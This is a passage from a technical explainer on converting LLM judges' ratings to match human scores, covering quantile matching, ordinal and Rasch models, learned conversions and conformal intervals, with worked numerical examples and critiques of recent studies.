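The judge's 3 has a cumulative share of 0.1. The human scores reach that share at 1, so 3 becomes 1. Likewise, 4 becomes 3 and 5 stays 5. The order of the answers does not change, and answers that tied before still tie.

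The match is only partial because of those ties. Three distinct judge scores can map to only three of the five human levels, so the converted scores contain no 2s or 4s. The conversion lowers the judge's average from 4.3 to 3.6, compared with a human average of 3.1. It also reduces the earth mover's distance between the judge and human distributions from 1.2 to 0.5.

The converted scores are still too high because the formula uses the top of each score's range. The judge's 5s cover the cumulative shares from 0.6 to 1.0, and three-quarters of the human scores in that range are 4s. Using the middle of the range, 0.8, would convert 5 to 4 and leave the other two conversions unchanged. The average would then be 3.2 and the distance 0.3. An exact match would require changing three-quarters of the judge's 5s to 4s, but the printed scores don't show which 5s to change.

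The conversion also changes the spacing between levels, so it can reverse the order of two systems' averages even though it never reverses the order of two individual answers. Changing the value of the lowest level similarly reversed the order of expected scores.

### A test of 17 conversions

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, November 2026) compared 17 conversions, two of them versions of quantile matching. GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B served as judges, rating answers from 1 to 5. The answers came from BiGGen Bench, FLASK, HelpSteer2, SummEval and UPHELD (assistant replies in longer conversations). The researchers kept 30 percent of the data for testing.

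The table gives median results for some of the conversions. The first row is calculated from the reported improvements.

| Conversion | Average absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Quantile matching, printed scores | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Quantile matching, score distributions | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Average of the nearest anchors | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
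| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Quantile matching reduced the error by 31 percent and the distance between the judge and human distributions by 28 percent. Using the judge's whole score distributions increased the reduction in distance to 34 percent. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing conversion with the smallest squared error, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Both made individual scores more accurate but moved the distribution further from the human one, as expected of methods that predict averages.

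Quantile matching also had a smaller error than isotonic regression, which is more surprising. This may be because absolute error is lowest, on average, for predictions close to the median human rating, whereas isotonic regression predicts the mean.

The conversion did not improve the ranking. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after conversion, and Kendall's tau-b stayed at 0.450. A non-decreasing conversion cannot reverse the order of two judge scores, although it can make them equal.

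Subasic and colleagues rank quantile matching first overall, but they credit it with seven of 15 first places in their results table and eleven in their conclusion. Their 17 conversions don't include a constant guess, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in error required the judge's scores.

The same problem affects the claim that conversion lets small judges replace large ones. Averaged over all methods, conversion brought GPT-OSS-20B's error to within 0.02 points of GPT-5's, closing 84 percent of the original difference. But replacing both judges' scores with the same constant would eliminate the difference completely. A smaller difference in error is therefore weak evidence that the small judge has become as good, especially since its ranking has not changed.

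### What a matching distribution can hide

Quantile matching doesn't use information about which judge score and human score belong to the same answer. Shuffling a judge's scores among the answers would leave the conversion and the resulting distribution unchanged. With the human shares in the example, shuffled scores whose distribution perfectly matched the human one would be off by 1.26 points on average, compared with only 0.9 points if every answer were given a 3.

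Matching can also erase a real improvement. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) ranks a judge's scores within a new block of conversation turns, then gives each rank the corresponding score from the same user's past ratings. This reproduces the user's rating habits without any ratings of the new turns, but it assumes that the user is about as satisfied as before. If every reply got better, the converted scores would still have the old average. A developer who wants to track quality is better off fitting the conversion once and applying it unchanged to each new system.

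### How many anchors a simple conversion needs

Most estimates of how many anchors (human-rated items) a simple conversion needs are around 100. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, results were about 9 percent worse than the best point in the same run when they stopped after 100 anchors, and 5 to 6 percent worse when they stopped after 200. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted straight lines to random samples of anchors and found no reliable gain with fewer than about 40. Showing the judge the same rated items as examples in its prompt worked better.

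Careful selection can reduce the number of conversations that need human ratings. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides a fixed set of 32 selected conversations, though at 128 conversations, random samples did nearly as well as selected ones. More flexible conversions need far more data. According to *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a straight line matched the human distribution better than a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution when both had 100 anchors, but the network did better on every measure with 1,500.

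The type of task also matters. On BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric, none of the conversions Subasic and colleagues tested came close to their error target. A judge may be strict on one rubric and generous on another, and a single conversion averages the two. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate conversion for each rubric or criterion, which requires new anchors for each.

### Ordinal models with a hidden quality

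A statistical model can describe people and judges together by assuming that both react to the same hidden quality. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, call their version Bridge. It uses the same threshold formula as the ordinal layers that developers train inside a model, but it works on the judge's output:

$$P(\text{human} \le k) = \sigma(\alpha_k - z_H), \qquad P(\text{judge} \le k) = \sigma(\eta_k - z_J).$$

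People and the judge have their own thresholds, α and η. The judge's hidden score depends on the human one and on measurable features *x* of the answer, such as its length:

$$z_J = \beta z_H + \gamma \cdot x.$$

Fitting the model requires the judge's probability for each rating, obtained either from its token probabilities or by sampling many ratings. A program finds the thresholds and hidden scores that best reproduce those probabilities, then uses the human ratings to estimate the human thresholds, β and γ.

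Suppose a judge's thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and its probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 are 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.61 and 0.27. These correspond to a hidden score of 4. If β is 2 and the features have no effect, the human hidden score is 4/2 = 2. With human thresholds of 0, 1, 2.5 and 4, the predicted probabilities of the human ratings are 0.12, 0.15, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.12. The most probable human rating is 3, compared with 4 for the judge, and the prediction is much less certain.

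Without features, the model for a five-point scale learns only five quantities from human ratings: four thresholds and β. Maia Polo and colleagues tested it with 20 to 320 human labels and six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. On BiGGen Bench and on Chatbot Arena comparisons, its predicted probabilities were more accurate than the judges' own. A version that ignored the order of the ratings did about as well, so assuming order mainly made the model simpler.

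With features such as answer length, Bridge can show how judges and people differ. All six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did when the hidden human quality was the same. Judges are usually criticised for favouring long answers, and Katoch and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 did so on MT-Bench, after allowing for the ability of the models that wrote them. Both findings can be true if people like length even more than judges do. Removing a judge's preference for length would then increase its disagreement with people.

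The results depend on the assumption that one quality underlies all the ratings and that the chosen features capture the differences. If an important feature is missing, its effect can be attributed to a correlated one. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as descriptive, not causal.

### Strict and lenient judges

Like the graded response model, the many-facet Rasch model estimates a hidden quality for each answer, but it sums up each rater's strictness in one number, the severity. In the version used by *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the odds of a rating of *c* + 1 rather than *c* are given by

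$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c.$$

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the threshold for the step from *c* to *c* + 1. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, δ is 0, and the thresholds are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A lenient judge with a severity of −1 would give it an average of 4.2, and a strict judge with a severity of 1 would give it 3.0. The model attributes the difference to the judges, so being rated by the strict one does not lower an answer's rank.

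If one judge rates everything, correcting for its severity shifts all the answers equally and changes no comparison between them. The correction matters when different judges rate different answers, and it requires enough answers rated by more than one judge to link the judges. Judges' severity can be compared without human ratings, but comparing judges with people requires people to rate some of the same answers and a single model that includes both groups. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate models to people and judges, so its severity estimates show which judges are strict relative to other judges, not relative to people.

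The model also assumes that a judge is equally strict with every answer. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption and adds that severity may drift over a sequence of ratings. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges of answers about images. On average, the judges rated answers with a human score of 1 too high by 0.89 to 1.98 points, and answers with a human score of 5 too low by 0.74 to 1.04 points. Some of this would happen with any noisy judge, since errors can only raise a 1 and lower a 5. Still, a single severity value describes such a judge poorly.

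*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that practitioners of Rasch measurement treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the property being measured. They do not usually respond by making the model more flexible. A judge that fits badly may need a clearer rubric, or may be the wrong judge for the task.

### Learning the conversion from more of the judge's output

Most of the methods above start from a single rating. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) instead asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation between a user and a technical-support chatbot. The questions covered overall satisfaction and qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. A small neural network used the score distributions for all nine questions to predict how a particular person would answer each one. Some of its weights were shared across annotators, while others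 were specific to one annotator.

This method needs more human data than a simple conversion does. Twenty-four professional annotators rated 250 artificial conversations, producing 741 sets of ratings, an average of 31 per annotator, and each set answered all nine questions. The annotator-specific weights also do not work for a person who has rated nothing.

GPT-3.5's rating of overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, predicted human scores less accurately than a constant guess. Its root-mean-square error was 0.98 points for printed scores and 0.86 for expected scores, compared with 0.82 for the constant guess. A learned conversion of that one rating reduced the error to 0.80. The network that used all nine questions reduced it to 0.40 and raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.40, from 0.18 for the expected score.

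The low error is inconsistent with the modest correlation. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.82, predictions with a correlation of 0.40 must have an error of at least 0.75. An error of 0.40 would require a correlation of about 0.87. Computing the correlation separately for each annotator and averaging the results could produce such a mismatch, because the network could predict that one person rates higher than another without ranking either person's conversations well. But the mismatch also appears in a version that had no information about the individual annotator. The extra questions probably helped, but by how much is uncertain.

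Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the annotator's own answers to the eight detailed questions in addition to GPT-3.5's score distributions. This raised the correlation on 223 conversations with real users from 0.35 to 0.72. With the annotator's answers alone, it was about 0.63, so better answers to the detailed questions could greatly improve the predictions.

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, turned the judge's written explanation into a vector and fitted a linear model that predicts the human score from this vector and the judge's printed score. With Prometheus 2 7B as the judge and about 860 human ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale, the mean squared error fell from 6.35 to 2.63.

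A constant guess had an error of 2.87, which would have achieved 93 percent of the same improvement. Most of the original error came from how the judge used the scale, and a constant guess avoids that error. On HelpSteer2, the error fell from 2.23 to 1.43, compared with 1.56 for a constant guess.

On the summaries, this model gave better scores but a slightly worse ranking, with Spearman's correlation falling from 0.315 to 0.292 and Kendall's tau from 0.272 to 0.214. Unlike quantile matching, the model can reorder answers, because two answers with the same printed score have different explanations. Ties can raise tau, so losing them may also account for part of its fall. On HelpSteer2, both correlations rose.

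### Conformal intervals

One can also report a range that should contain the human rating, instead of correcting the judge's score. Conformal prediction sets the width of this range from the predictor's errors on rated examples. Suppose there are 99 rated examples that were not used to fit the predictor, and the 90th smallest error is 1.6 points. A predicted score of 3.4 then gets a range from 1.8 to 5, which leaves 2, 3, 4 and 5 as possible ratings. Over many new answers from the same population, at least 90 percent of such ranges will contain the human rating, however the errors are distributed.

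*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied the method to judges of text. In April 2026, Kumar and colleagues extended it to LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 5,700 answers to questions about images. Their main version builds the intervals in four steps:

1. It takes the log-probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 at the score position.
2. A small neural network, trained on human ratings, turns these five numbers into a predicted distribution of human scores.
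3. For the rated answers, the program calculates how improbable each human score was under the prediction, and finds the limit that 90 percent of them stay within.
4. For a new answer, the interval covers the scores that stay within the same limit.

The intervals had an average width of 2.85 points for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4, or 71 to 78 percent of the four points between 1 and 5. For LLaVA-Critic, the share of the scale ranged from 52 percent for judging the aesthetics of images to 88 percent for questions about infographics. Extending the intervals to whole scores widened them to between 3.41 and 3.70 points and raised the share that contained the human rating to 98 percent.

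For comparison with these widths, a fixed range of 2 to 5 is 3 points wide and would give almost the intended coverage without using the judge. By Kumar and colleagues' counts, 88.8 percent of the human scores were in that range. The three judges' own scores matched the human score 32 to 34 percent of the time, hardly better than the 31 percent that always answering 4 would achieve.

The intervals were wide partly because only one person rated each answer, so the intervals had to allow for that person's quirks as well as the judge's errors. On a set of image captions rated by several people, LLaVA-Critic's intervals were only 0.68 points wide, or 17 percent of the scale. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the task and the quality of the human ratings matter more than the judge. But good human ratings help only if the judge can do the task. On a sample of the same captions, Phi-4's intervals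 were 3.60 points wide, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human ratings, compared with 0.91 for LLaVA-Critic.

Gemini had the narrowest intervals even though it put almost all the probability on a single rating for most answers. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to useful differences among the tiny remaining probabilities. Suppose Gemini gives two answers a 4 with a probability of 0.995. For the first answer, a 5 has a probability of 0.004 and a 1 has a probability of 0.00001. For the second, those two probabilities are swapped. The expected scores are nearly the same, but the natural logarithms of 0.004 and 0.00001 are −5.5 and −11.5, a difference that the network can easily use.

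The probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the network learns from human ratings what each pattern means. However, Gemini's printed scores also had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.46. Kumar and colleagues did not build intervals from the printed scores alone, so their experiment does not show how much the small probabilities added.

The guaranteed coverage is also only an average over all answers. Before they were extended to whole scores, LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human score for only 53 percent of the answers that people rated 1. A developer who uses the intervals to catch bad answers should check the coverage for those answers separately. This requires many anchors, because bad answers are often rare. Kumar and colleagues used about 2,900 anchors for the whole set, and with 1,700 the coverage fell only slightly, to 88.7 percent.

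### Good rankings with unreliable scores

In the simplest case, a judge ranks correctly but uses the scale differently from people, for example by giving ratings only in the top half, and a simple conversion fully corrects the difference.

Such differences are common enough to change which judges look acceptable. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, of which 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with people's actual scores about as well as people agreed with one another. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred cleaned-up code to the raw version, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. Because there were only one human rater and 20 pairs, it is unclear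 which of them was wrong, but a correlation would not have revealed the disagreement.

A conversion cannot add information that the judge lacks. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), isotonic regression brought judges' average scores to within 0.003 points of the workers' average rating, but a constant removed the average error about as well. The converted scores explained at most 8.5 percent of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the unexplained variation comes from differences between the workers, which no judge could predict from the answers.

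The correlation also depends on how much quality varies within the test set. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation is 0.83. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation is 0.45, even though the errors are the same size. This may explain part of what Kumar and colleagues call ranking-scoring decoupling. LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation, 0.51, on questions about charts, where its intervals were 3.08 points wide. On a set based on Wikipedia images, the correlation was only 0.16, but the intervals were narrower, at 2.38 points. Kumar and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison for tasks like the chart questions, but they did not test it.

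A judge can rank the answers to every question perfectly and still give scores that no single conversion can match to human ratings. Suppose people give two answers to an easy question a 4 and a 5, and two answers to a hard question a 1 and a 2. The judge gives the answers to each question a 3 and a 4. The order is right both times, but the judge's 3 corresponds to a human rating of 4 on the easy question and 1 on the hard one. The best single conversion turns 3 into 2.5 and 4 into 3.5, which leaves every score wrong by 1.5 points. This judge would be reliable for choosing the better answer to a question, but not for deciding whether that answer is good enough to use. To detect this problem, the anchors have to include several answers to each of many questions, so that one can check the order within questions separately from the average level of each question.
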